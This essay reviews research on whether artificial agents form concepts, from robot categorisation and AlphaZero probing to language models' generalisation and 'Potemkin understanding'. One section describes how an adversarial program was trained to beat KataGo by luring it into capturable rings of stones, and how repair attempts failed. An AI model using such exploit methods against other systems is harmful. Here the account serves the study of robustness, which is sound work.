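The agents represent each photograph as a direction in space and measure how similar two photographs are by the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a word covers horses and deer, which lie 60 degrees apart. Their average lies halfway between them. If a photograph of a dog also lies there, its similarity to the average is 1, while horses and deer only reach .87, so an agent that compares photographs with the average picks the dog. An agent that remembers particular horses and deer picks a new horse instead, because the horse's similarity to a remembered one is close to 1 and the dog's is only .87.

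Vera's agents dealt only with pictures and words, and they relied on a vision program that was trained beforehand and kept fixed during the experiments. Which words they could learn depended heavily on that program. When a word covered kinds of thing that the program represented very differently, accuracy fell towards chance. Vera also tested pairs of things that were related in meaning but looked different, and pairs that looked alike but were unrelated in meaning. Accuracy depended on how different the things looked, and how closely they were related in meaning had no detectable effect.

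### The same person in a different jacket

Concept cells respond to the same person in many different photographs. In *Multimodal Person Concept Model for Person Identification under Varying Observation Conditions*, Okitani and Hagiwara (2026) tried to give a robot something similar. They use "context" to mean the conditions in which the robot meets someone, including clothing, background noise and what the person says.

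Six people in their twenties introduced themselves for three minutes each. Software cut the recordings into 108 ten-second clips, each with a picture, a sound and a transcript, but no name label or count of the people. Each clip started as its own group, and the program then repeatedly reassigned clips. A clip is more likely to join an existing group if the group already has many clips and the clip fits it well, but there is always some chance that it will start a new group. This lets the program set the number of people itself, which Araki's robot couldn't do.

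Okitani and Hagiwara then tested the program on new recordings with every combination of changed appearance, added noise and errors in the transcript. Its average accuracy was .89, compared with .88 for an ordinary method that was given the number of people, six. The program could also identify people correctly when it had formed the wrong number of groups, for instance by splitting one person into two. On a real robot, the program needed only a single picture or sound to identify the right person and retrieve what that person had said earlier.

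This is some of the best evidence that an artificial agent can recover the same stored representation when the surroundings change, though the test involved only six people. The study also relied on large pretrained programs to turn pictures and sounds into features.

In *HiMaCon* (2025), a robot learns concepts of what it is doing from unlabelled recordings of movements. A network must use these concepts to reconstruct what all the sensors reported from the readings of only some of them. In MLDA, the category explains everything the senses have in common, so once the robot knows a toy's category, seeing the toy doesn't help it predict the toy's sound any better. In *HiMaCon*, the concept describes how the senses go together. Once a robot knows that it is opening a drawer, for example, it should be better able to predict from the picture what its hand will feel. The method relies on the idea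 that such connections stay the same from one scene to another.

### Running away from yellow shapes

Florentin Wörgötter, another author of the 2018 survey, later helped to build a small neural network that starts from the survey's distinction and goes beyond grouping. Tamosiunaite, Kulvicius and Wörgötter (2021), in *Bootstrapping Concept Formation in Small Neural Networks*, treat categories as clusters of similar things and concepts as rules or relations that build on them. They describe three steps from one to the other:

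1. Drawing a boundary. A program can arrange colours so that similar ones lie next to each other without being able to say where red ends. Deciding what is red and what isn't gives the agent a "nascent" concept.
2. Relating concepts to each other, as when someone knows that a traffic light has a red lamp at the top.
3. Acting on the concept, so that its consequences are observable. People eventually do this in words. But a three-year-old who can hand over the red pencil, and can't yet answer what colour it is, already has part of the ability.

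The network controls an imaginary agent that looks at pictures that each show one shape, which is big, medium or small and yellow, magenta or cyan. The agent starts with a reflex to run when something looms over it. Big shapes come before looming ones, so it learns to run as soon as it sees a big shape. The pictures also follow a hidden rule that yellow shapes on the left are usually big, which holds for 246 of the 288 such pictures used in training. Tamosiunaite and colleagues compare the rule to seeing something yellow and half hidden at a water hole, where it is wise to run before the whole tiger comes into view.

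Separate groups of 300 model neurons learn to respond to big shapes, to yellow ones and to shapes on the left. Further layers sharpen these responses to nearly yes or no, which is the boundary in step 1. Another group learns to respond when the signals for yellow and left are both present. This group is usually active at the same time as the "big" group, which strengthens the connection between them (step 2). The "big" group then sends feedback to the layers that process the picture. On average, this feedback closely resembles the activity that a big shape produces (correlation .96), so the agent runs as if it had seen something big.

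The researchers tested the network on 600 pictures of medium and small yellow shapes on the left. The agent failed to run in about 88 percent of cases without feedback and about 14 percent with it. On ordinary pictures, its errors rose only from nearly zero to 2.2 percent.

Running counts as correct in this test even though the shapes were medium or small, so an agent that went by the size it saw would get nearly everything wrong. The fall in error therefore measures how firmly the agent follows the rule. Following the rule is wise only if small yellow things really are parts of hidden tigers.

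The agent's behaviour did at least depend on the evidence. The agent still usually ran when up to a third of the yellow shapes on the left in training were exceptions to the rule, but it ran less and less as the exceptions increased beyond that. When 42 percent were exceptions, some copies of the network followed the rule and others didn't.

### How much of the rule was in the wiring

The network learned that yellow and left go with big, but the researchers had chosen in advance which link it could learn. They provided groups of neurons for yellow, for left, and for the combination of the two, and a path from the combination group to "big". If left is the only position that counts, there are 162 possible rules in which two features of a shape predict a third, such as "small triangles are cyan", and the researchers wired up one of them.

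The network still had something to learn within that wiring. When the researchers replaced yellow with magenta, which has no special connection with big shapes on the left, the link to "big" didn't form. So the network used experience to test whether a rule was true, but its wiring determined which rule it tested. Tamosiunaite and colleagues acknowledge the wiring. They say it saves time, and that their earlier study showed such groups and connections can also develop through learning.

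The agent learned the rule without labels, but its vision also depended heavily on supervised training. The layers that process the pictures came from a network that had been trained with labels to tell the 27 kinds of shape apart. The researchers had added an extra output for "left" because the signal was otherwise too weak.

In *SNN-based online learning of concepts and action laws in an open world*, Grimaud, Longin and Herzig (2024) let the agent choose the rules. The agent moves around a simple world of numbered boxes, some of them unpleasant, and its memory links features that occur together. It can form a concept of one particular box as well as a concept of pleasant boxes in general. In this system, one concept is more general than another if it has only some of the other's features, so an example and a concept differ only in degree, as in Cobweb.

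The agent also learns concepts of actions, which consist of a starting situation, a movement and an outcome. One such concept is the rule that a step north-east from a pleasant box leads to another pleasant box. When a door opened to a second room, the agent could mostly act properly there at once, because the general rules still held. When the researchers moved one of the room's features, the agent quickly revised its rules. But Grimaud and colleagues assume that the agent's senses give it a complete and correct list of features, so part of the wiring problem is left to perception.

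Their agent is also designed to forget. Its memory is finite and it keeps encountering new things, so it discards details and old, unused memories to make room. Its concepts only need to last as long as they are useful.

An agent may even manage without anything that looks like a stored category. In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, Hayes (2026) trained agents to find food and avoid threats on a small grid while their energy ran down. Hayes uses Lisa Feldman Barrett and Earl Miller's idea that categorising means treating things as equivalent for a purpose, which is close to Barsalou's goal-derived categories. The agents' internal states early in a run gave some indication of whether it would succeed, and clearly showed when energy was low. The best prediction of success correctly ranked a random pair of runs, one successful and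 one not, about 80 percent of the time. But the states didn't fall into clean groups, and Hayes explicitly doesn't claim that the agents have symbolic categories or concepts.

### Concepts that several agents share

None of these agents has to agree with anyone else about its categories, whereas a child who learns the word "apple" has to use it roughly as other people do. Tadahiro Taniguchi, the first author of the 2018 survey, has since proposed that groups of people arrive at shared words by collective predictive coding. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its model of the world when a prediction is wrong. Taniguchi's *Collective predictive coding hypothesis* extends this theory to a community, which adjusts its words until those words help everyone predict what they perceive.

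*Atom as an Agent* (2026) gives the example of people looking at one apple from different positions. Each predicts only what she will perceive, but the shared word "apple" connects their views into one description. In the mathematical models, each agent has its own internal representation, and the word is a separate variable that the agents infer together without access to one another's representations.

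They can do this by means of the Metropolis–Hastings naming game, which *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (2026) describes as the representative implementation of the idea:

1. Two agents attend to the same object, and each infers a category for it from her own senses.
2. One of them proposes a name that fits her category.
3. The other compares how well the new name and her current name for the object fit her own category. If the new one fits at least as well, she adopts it. If it fits only half as well, she adopts it with a probability of one half.
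4. Both update what they know about the name, and they swap roles.

After many rounds, the names come to reflect the evidence of both agents, as if one mind had combined all their observations.

If Taniguchi is right, part of the stability that people attribute to concepts may belong to the shared words. Someone's own category of apples could change with every apple she eats and still seem fixed, because other people keep using the word the same way. But the 2018 survey points out that a symbol system only looks fixed in a large community over a short time, and drifts in small groups and over longer periods.

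Researchers have extended the hypothesis beyond names for objects. *On Parallelism in Music and Language* (2025) applies it to music, with emotional states in place of sensory ones, and *Beyond Individuals* (2025) applies it to memory and attention. But its support still comes mainly from computer models, which show that agents can reach agreement in this way, not that people do.

Vera's experiments suggest that agents can also agree simply because they see things the same way. Agents that had learned the invented words from different photographs converged on a shared vocabulary, mostly for this reason. Feedback from other agents improved their agreement a little and hardly changed their internal representations, but the agents' vision was fixed, which left little room for change. A better test would use agents that perceive different things and so need each other's words. *Multiagent Multimodal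 Categorization for Symbol Emergence* (2021) extends MLDA in this direction, so that an agent can use a name from another agent to predict something it hasn't sensed itself.

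## Whether a Go or chess program has concepts of its game

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had no words for things, unlike the agents that learn names from one another. The 2018 survey uses AlphaGo to explain why a concept needs some connection with language. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other.

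### AlphaGo and the category of board games

In their survey, Taniguchi and colleagues treat all possible Go games as a category based on their shared features. AlphaGo's skill lies in the weights of its neural network, which are numbers adjusted by training. In 2018, neither AlphaGo nor anybody else could use those weights to explain the goal of Go or the strategies for reaching it. Taniguchi and colleagues call the goal and strategies the essence of the category, and conclude that AlphaGo has no concept of Go. Human players have one because they can talk about strategy.

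The goal is a weaker example than the strategies, which nobody had written down. Programmers write the rules and the scoring into the software that trains such a network, so anyone can read the goal there.

The survey then describes a hypothetical agent that also masters checkers, Monopoly and chess. By grouping similar strategies, the agent could tell the games apart and form the category of board games, but it would still have only "a collection of exemplars". To have the concept, it would need to work out which strategies are essential to board games and represent other features the games share, even ones it hadn't used to group them. The survey's examples are a flat board divided into segments and pieces that move horizontally.

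Go doesn't fit the last of these, because a stone stays where the player puts it until the opponent captures it. A much better definition is hard to find. Wittgenstein used games as his example of family resemblance because he thought that no single feature was common to all of them. If having the concept of a board game requires being able to state what is essential to board games, many people who own board games may not have it.

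Later research bears mostly on the first example. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), but it used a separate network for each game, so no single network learned several games that it could group together.

### Human ideas in a program that never saw a human game

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess ideas in its network.

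They defined a concept as any rule that turns a chess position into a number. A simple one gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose programmers had written formulas for things like the safety of the king. The researchers fed up to 100,000 positions from human games into AlphaZero's network and recorded the activity *z* of its model neurons, layer by layer. For each concept and layer, they then trained a probe, which is a weighted sum that tries to predict the concept's value:

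$$g(z) = w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + \dots + w_nz_n + b$$

For yes-or-no concepts, another step turns the sum into a probability. Only the probe's weights *w* change during training, and a penalty pushes most of them to zero. If the probe does well on 30,000 new positions, the layer must contain information about the concept in an easily readable form.

Probes found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network. For many of them, probes did poorly on the raw board and on a network with random weights, so training must have made the information easier to read. Most of it appeared after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Some of the agreement with human formulas later declined. For example, as AlphaZero got stronger, its network first matched Stockfish's assessment of threats more closely and then less closely.

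McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations, not causes. The network might contain information about pairs of bishops but not use it. A probe can also find only concepts that a person already knows how to define, so it can't show whether AlphaZero has concepts of its own.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Its early layers represented ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent. The network is rated about 2750 in ordinary chess but drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. Much of its skill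 therefore seems to depend on familiar positions.

### Teaching four grandmasters

To look for ideas that people don't already have, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from the program's own choices. Their method has four steps:

1. AlphaZero searches ahead from a position, and the researchers record the line of play it prefers and some weaker lines it rejects.
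2. They look for a list of weights, one for each model neuron in a layer, that scores the preferred line higher than the rejected ones at every move. They choose a list that is mostly zeros. This list is the candidate concept.
3. They check that another program can learn the concept. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of the positions that illustrate the concept. It trains on some of these positions, and the researchers test it on the rest. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
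4. They keep a concept only if patterns in AlphaZero's games reproduce it better than patterns in grandmasters' games do. This removed another 27.1 percent.

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. They first tried puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

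| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Reported gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

The last gain is 9 points if one counts 15 puzzles in the second set, as in the table. The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

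In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness mattered several moves later, when AlphaZero gave up its queen, usually counted as nine points, for a bishop and a knight, which together count as six. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before seeing such examples and two of four afterward.

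The weak point is that no comparison group of grandmasters studied random positions. When the student was a program, Schut and colleagues also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. They mention that the grandmasters may have just become readier to look for strange moves, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. Four puzzles per concept in each phase are too few to tell whether this happened.

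Even so, the results undermine the survey's claim that nobody can extract strategies from such a network, at least if a strategy can be a list of weights with positions that illustrate it. The survey also requires an explanation in words, which Schut and colleagues don't offer. They gave the grandmasters no names or descriptions, and warn that labels would oversimplify the concepts. The players learned from a handful of examples, which is how people acquire a category in the survey's sense.

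People can learn a lot from a program in this way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players have improved since AlphaGo by breaking away from traditional strategies.

### Explaining moves in words

Language models can now write English explanations of a chess program's moves. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tested how good these explanations are. They took 100 positions from master games and used Stockfish 18 to play on from the best move and from a weaker one. A language model saw four positions reached after each move and had to write a rule that was true after the best move and false after the other. They then tested the rule on 24 new positions of three kinds, including positions where the player had started well and then thrown the advantage away. The rule's score was its lowest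 accuracy on any of the three kinds, so a rule that was always true would score zero.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1 percent, and the best of eight models scored 17.3 percent. The models tended to pick out accidental details of the board, such as a black pawn on a particular square.

The models did better with a method called BinProp, in which they propose general rules and a program checks each one against 200,000 positions. The program keeps the rules that are true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. Being ahead in material, for example, was true of 61.5 percent of the winning positions and 5.5 percent of the losing ones. Using rules that passed this check, Fable 5 scored 29.6 percent.

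Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred BinProp's 60 percent of the time, though the margin of error includes 50 percent. When two players judged the same pair of explanations, they agreed 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Apparently even strong players often disagree about why a position is good.

None of these explanations came from inside Stockfish. Press and Golubev say that their score measures how well an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it matches the program's own reasoning. Someone could therefore explain AlphaGo's moves well without knowing anything about its weights.

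### Rings of stones

The strongest evidence that Go programs lack something comes from their defeats. In Go, connected stones form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, which also learned by playing against itself. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up which moves KataGo's network favoured. It first learned to get KataGo to end the game too early. After the researchers blocked that, it learned to lead KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captured.

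The adversarial program won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than any human, and 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo took ten million steps of search per move. Yet the adversarial program loses to human amateurs. In its games against the program, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often lowered that estimate only one move before it lost its ring of stones.

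Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an amateur Go expert, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that such rings rarely occur in human games, although a simple strategy reliably produces them.

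In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that the network misjudges rings of stones because it counts liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. If each stone adds its own liberties to the total it receives and passes the result on in the same direction, the total is correct when it reaches the end of a straight row. But in a ring of 12 stones with two liberties, the total is 2 after 12 steps, 4 after 24 and 6 after 36, so the ring looks much safer than it is. A correct method would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimated that vulnerable large rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, so the wrong method rarely affects play. In support of his explanation, he reported that KataGo's errors consistently disappear when someone edits the position to break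 the ring.

### Attempts at repair

Training KataGo on examples did not fully fix the problem, which suggests that it lacked more than examples. In December 2022 its developers began starting a small share of its practice games (0.08 percent at first) from positions with rings. It soon beat the original attacker nearly every time, but after further training, the attacker won 47 percent of its games against the repaired version.

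Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version and tried two repairs of their own. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in which any two points on the board can exchange information directly. These are the results against newly trained attackers, with 65,536 steps of search per move for the defender:

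| Repair | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in KataGo's training, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. One attacker won 81 percent of its games against the nine-round version at 512 steps of search, but only 4 percent at 4,096 steps. All the attackers in the table still used rings.

The vision transformer's failure counts against part of Wu's explanation, which blamed a type of network that passes information only between neighbouring points. The rest could still be right. Whatever the network, adding up liberties without keeping track of them may be the easier method, and rings are rare in practice games.

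### A missing concept or missing examples

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs easily learn, even after training on many examples of it. Wu gives more weight to the examples. He reported in 2023 that KataGo's judgments of rings changed dramatically within two months of the new training and were still improving.

I think both are right, because the shortage of examples explains why the concept is missing. The definition of a liberty doesn't depend on the shape of the group, so someone who has grasped it can apply it to the first ring she sees. KataGo needed examples of rings, and then more examples when the rings changed in size or had different stones inside them. People find these variations subtle and no harder to defend against. By the third criterion, extension beyond the examples learned, KataGo does well on almost every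 position that arises in normal play and badly on these rings.

It may be fairer to say that KataGo has a faulty concept of liberties, just as a child who thinks all apples are red has a faulty concept of apples. The comparison with people is also a little unfair, because no grandmaster has had to play thousands of games, without learning anything, against an opponent that keeps learning. People might have exploitable blind spots too. But an amateur who loses a ring of stones can be told why and avoid it in the next game, and nobody has found an equally quick correction for KataGo.

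Giving the network more information doesn't always help either. Tseng and colleagues found an attack without rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't take one back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a signal marking the moves that this rule forbids.

### Who has to put it into words

The survey requires strategies to be "extractable and explainable", which could mean that an outsider can get them out of the agent or that the agent can state them. The AlphaGo passage covers both, since it says that neither AlphaGo nor anyone else could extract or explain its strategies.

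If it is enough for an outsider to extract the concepts, the verdict on AlphaGo was premature. The survey requires only that extraction be possible, and the fact that no one's methods worked in 2018 didn't show that it was impossible. McGrath and colleagues and Schut and colleagues have since had some success with AlphaZero, whose network is similar. The requirement still excludes some networks, since probes find little in one with random weights.

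But an outsider can also extract things that hardly amount to a concept. An experimenter can write out the whole list of tree slides that Vaughan's pigeons learned to treat alike, but the list is arbitrary. Pelrine extracted a strategy from the ring attacker that he could explain to a novice, even though the attacker can't play Go well enough to beat one. If Wu is right, KataGo's mistaken way of counting liberties is one of the easiest parts of its knowledge to put into words.

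If an agent must be able to state a concept's content to have the concept, AlphaZero has none, however well it plays, because it outputs only moves and an estimate of who will win. A language model attached to it could supply the words, but they might not come from the knowledge that chooses the moves. This requirement also excludes a lot of human knowledge. Most English speakers can't state the rule that makes "big red apple" sound better than "red big apple", though linguists have worked it out from what speakers say. The grandmasters in Schut's study could comment on individual moves, and some of them got better at solving the puzzles, but nobody showed that they could state what the puzzles for one concept had in common.

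Machery does not count knowledge of grammar as a concept because too few mental processes can use it. AlphaZero's knowledge of chess is limited in much the same way. AlphaZero uses it only to choose moves and judge positions, whereas a human player can also use hers to teach a beginner or compare chess with draughts. This limit seems to me a better reason to doubt that AlphaZero has concepts than its lack of words, and the same criterion applies to people, animals and machines.

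Animals and babies also can't state what they know, but the survey credits some animals with concepts. An earlier section on evolution describes a creature that repeats an action in many situations and extracts what they have in common, such as what has to be true beforehand and what happens afterwards. Taniguchi and colleagues say that such an animal has "formed a concept of the action", and that signs come only at the very end of the process. This is inconsistent with requiring the agent to state the concept, though an observer might still be able to describe it for the animal.

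An observer's description can be wrong, however. That Mandler and McDonough's babies know that animals drink is only a hypothesis, since they may be responding just to mouths. A toy animal without a mouth would test this, because the two explanations predict different behavior. Rings of stones provided a similar test for KataGo, whose play had until then given people good reason to say that it understood liberties.

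## What language models store and what they take from the prompt

Unlike AlphaZero, language models can put almost any concept into words. It is less clear whether stable representations underlie the words, and whether a model that can define a concept can also use it.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word. It holds information in two places, its weights and the prompt. The weights normally stay fixed once people start using the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that they stay fixed even when a model learns a new task from examples in the prompt, and only its internal activity changes. If a prompt mentions that someone's dog is called Biscuit, the model can use the name while it has that prompt, but it doesn't store the name in its weights.

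The 2018 survey's distinction might apply here, with the weights as the long-term memory that holds concepts and the prompt as the source of the context and examples from which the model infers a category. An early experiment seemed to support this.

### Rules in the weights, examples in the prompt

Suppose a learner is told that a red circle and a red square are both called "dax" and a green square is called "wug", and must then name a green circle. A learner who looks for the simplest rule will see that colour alone explains the names and answer "wug". A learner who compares the green circle with remembered examples, as exemplar theory proposes, will be undecided, because it shares one feature with the red circle and one with the green square.

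Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, used this test on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They first trained small transformers from scratch on abstract items with the same structure. When the networks had learned the names during training, and so stored them in their weights, they always followed the rule. When the named examples were in the prompt, the networks split their answers evenly between the two names, as a pure exemplar model would.

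Chan and colleagues got a different result when they tested language models trained on large amounts of text. With the examples in the prompt, a model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule. A model with 7 billion did so less, and one with 1 billion behaved almost exactly like an exemplar model. Chan and colleagues suggested that large models learn to look for rules because language is full of them. In support of this, they got a small transformer to follow rules in its prompt by first training it on problems that required rules.

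The clear division between rules and examples held only for the small networks, and the researchers could remove it even there through training. A model learns how to generalise from its prompt, and what it learns is stored in its weights. Chan and colleagues also couldn't test how the large models generalise from their weights, since that would have meant retraining them on controlled data.

### The same facts in both places

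Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, later made the comparison with Google's 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave it the same invented facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new material.

In one test, the training sentences named a fictional celebrity and then described her, for example as the director of a certain film. Given the description, the model had to pick the celebrity's name. After fine-tuning, it almost never chose correctly because it tended to pick names that had come at the end of training sentences. When its prompt contained all the training sentences, it was nearly always right.

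Lampinen and colleagues also ran a test closer to ordinary knowledge of categories. They took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. For example, "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes", and "mammals are warm-blooded" became "abmes are rony". The model should work out that gruds are rony. It again did better with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, but the difference was smaller. The fine-tuned model could now reverse some facts, perhaps because other facts in the same body of knowledge pointed to the answer. Both versions had trouble with categories when the material gave only the larger category they belonged to.

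In these results, facts in the weights were harder to use in new ways than facts in the prompt, much as people find it easier to draw conclusions from a page in front of them than from something they read last year. This doesn't fit the idea that the weights hold the more general kind of knowledge. But when Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt and added these inferences to the fine-tuning material, fine-tuning often did better than putting the facts in the prompt.

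In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) got a different result with artificial languages, whose "sentences" are strings of symbols that follow a hidden grammar. They tested whether 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Most models did better on new strings from the language the models had studied after fine-tuning than with the examples in the prompt, but the two methods did equally well on strings from other languages. Learning from the prompt also depended heavily on the model and on which symbols the language used.

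Ghosh and colleagues attribute the conflicting results of earlier studies to unfair comparisons, such as fine-tuning for too short a time. Their own study leaves out large models, even though they found that size helps learning from the prompt but not fine-tuning. The tasks also differ, since finding a grammar in a thousand strings isn't much like drawing a conclusion from two facts. Neither fine-tuning nor learning from the prompt seems to be more flexible in general.

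People may have two ways of learning as well. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) uses the distinction to explain why people get better at combining rules in new ways when they practise related problems in blocks instead of mixed together. In its simulations, networks that could learn only by changing their weights were poor at combining rules.

### Fast, red and broken airplanes

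Suppose a model has learned that airplanes are fast. It should apply this to red airplanes, but not to airplanes with broken engines. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tested this default and its exceptions with 199 pairs of a category and a feature. They used two families of open models: Pythia, in ten sizes from 14 million to 12 billion weights, and OLMo 3, with 7 and 32 billion. For each sentence, they measured how close the feature came to being the model's top prediction for the next word. They then checked whether the sentences came out in the right order:

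| The feature "fast" should be | Models got this right |
|---|---|
| about as likely for red airplanes as for airplanes | 71% of the time in the smallest model, up to 96% in larger ones |
| more likely for airplanes with strong engines than for airplanes | 82% in the smallest, about 50% in the largest |
| more likely for red airplanes than for airplanes with broken engines | 45 to 58%, whatever the size |
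| more likely for airplanes with broken engines than for slow airplanes | 10 to 24%, whatever the size |

Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Larger models had a stronger default answer but were no better at adjusting it to the context. Mun and colleagues suspect that large models memorise the basic fact so strongly that the context has little effect.

A ceiling effect may explain part of this. If "fast" is already one of a large model's most likely endings for "airplanes are", mentioning strong engines can't make it much more likely, just as a related sentence didn't speed people up when they confirmed that skunks smell. But a ceiling can't explain why broken engines made so little difference. The last row of the table matters less because neither sentence is true, and the models may have favoured "slow airplanes are fast" only because opposites often appear near each other in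 text.

To find out what produces flexibility, Mun and colleagues trained a small model (68 million weights) on children's stories to which they added two invented categories, one of which was pezzdens, which are fast. When the stories only repeated that pezzdens are fast, the model kept the default when details were irrelevant in 90 percent of tests, but a helpful context strengthened the feature in only 3 percent. When the stories instead gave circumstances in which pezzdens are or aren't fast, the model kept the default in 35 percent of tests and a helpful context strengthened the feature in 62 percent. The model apparently needed both plain statements and circumstances. A mixture of all sentence types scored best overall, at 51 percent, but circumstances alone scored 49 percent. The experiment covered only two categories and one very small model, and in the large open models most of the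 correlations with the training text were weak.

Still, the small model's response to context depended on the kind of text it was trained on. This complicates the contrast between a stable concept in memory and a context that changes it from outside, because a model can learn and store how a context should affect a feature.

People also know that some properties belong to a kind of thing and others only tend to go with it. Airplanes have wings and airplanes have passengers, but only the wings are part of being an airplane. In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2024), 84 people rated sentences from -3 (false) to 3 (true). They rated "airplanes have wings" 2.9, and 2.6 when the sentence began "because they are airplanes". Adding those words to the sentence about passengers lowered its rating from 1.8 to 0.6. The psychologist Sandeep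 Prasada and others have argued that nobody could learn this distinction by association, because the two kinds of sentence have the same form.

Hu and colleagues tested whether eight language models distinguish the two kinds of property. In six older models, from BERT to GPT-2, they compared the model's internal numbers for "airplanes" with those for each property. Wings were closer than passengers, but the difference mostly disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how common each property is. They asked the other two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the sentences, as people had. After the same adjustment, GPT-3.5's ratings barely separated the two kinds of property, while GPT-4's clearly did. GPT-4's ratings also agreed better with people's from one thing to the next, with a correlation of .61, against .49 for GPT-3.5.

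The older models may have done worse partly because the researchers tested them differently, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got the same questions. GPT-4, which dates from 2023, succeeded at something GPT-3.5 could hardly do. Text therefore seems to be enough to learn the distinction, at least in principle, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on. A failure in one generation of models is also poor evidence about the next.

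### Defining a concept and failing to use it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found that a model can explain a concept correctly but fail to apply it. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then filled in a missing word in such a poem with one that didn't rhyme. When asked, the model recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

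Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write it wrongly, so a correct definition is good evidence that she can write one. If a model can go wrong in ways that no person would, a correct definition is much weaker evidence. They call this false appearance of understanding "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages.

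They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. They then had to do three things with each concept they had defined correctly:

1. Say whether something was an example of it. They were wrong about 28 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. (The paper doubles this figure, so that guessing scores 1, and reports .55.)
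2. Produce an example that met certain conditions. They failed 40 percent of the time.
3. Edit something so that it became an example or stopped being one. They failed 40 percent of the time here too.

The researchers also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to say whether it was one. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, did so at most about 2 percent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues blame the failures on incoherent concepts, but that doesn't fit DeepSeek-R1 very well, since it rarely contradicted itself and still scored about as badly as the other models on the three tasks.

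Mancoridis and colleagues did not test any people. They give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but a student can learn the definition of Pareto optimality by heart and still fail to recognise a case of it. To partly address this objection, they also analysed separately the cases where a model had both defined a concept and classified several examples correctly. The model's answers to further questions were only modestly better in those cases.

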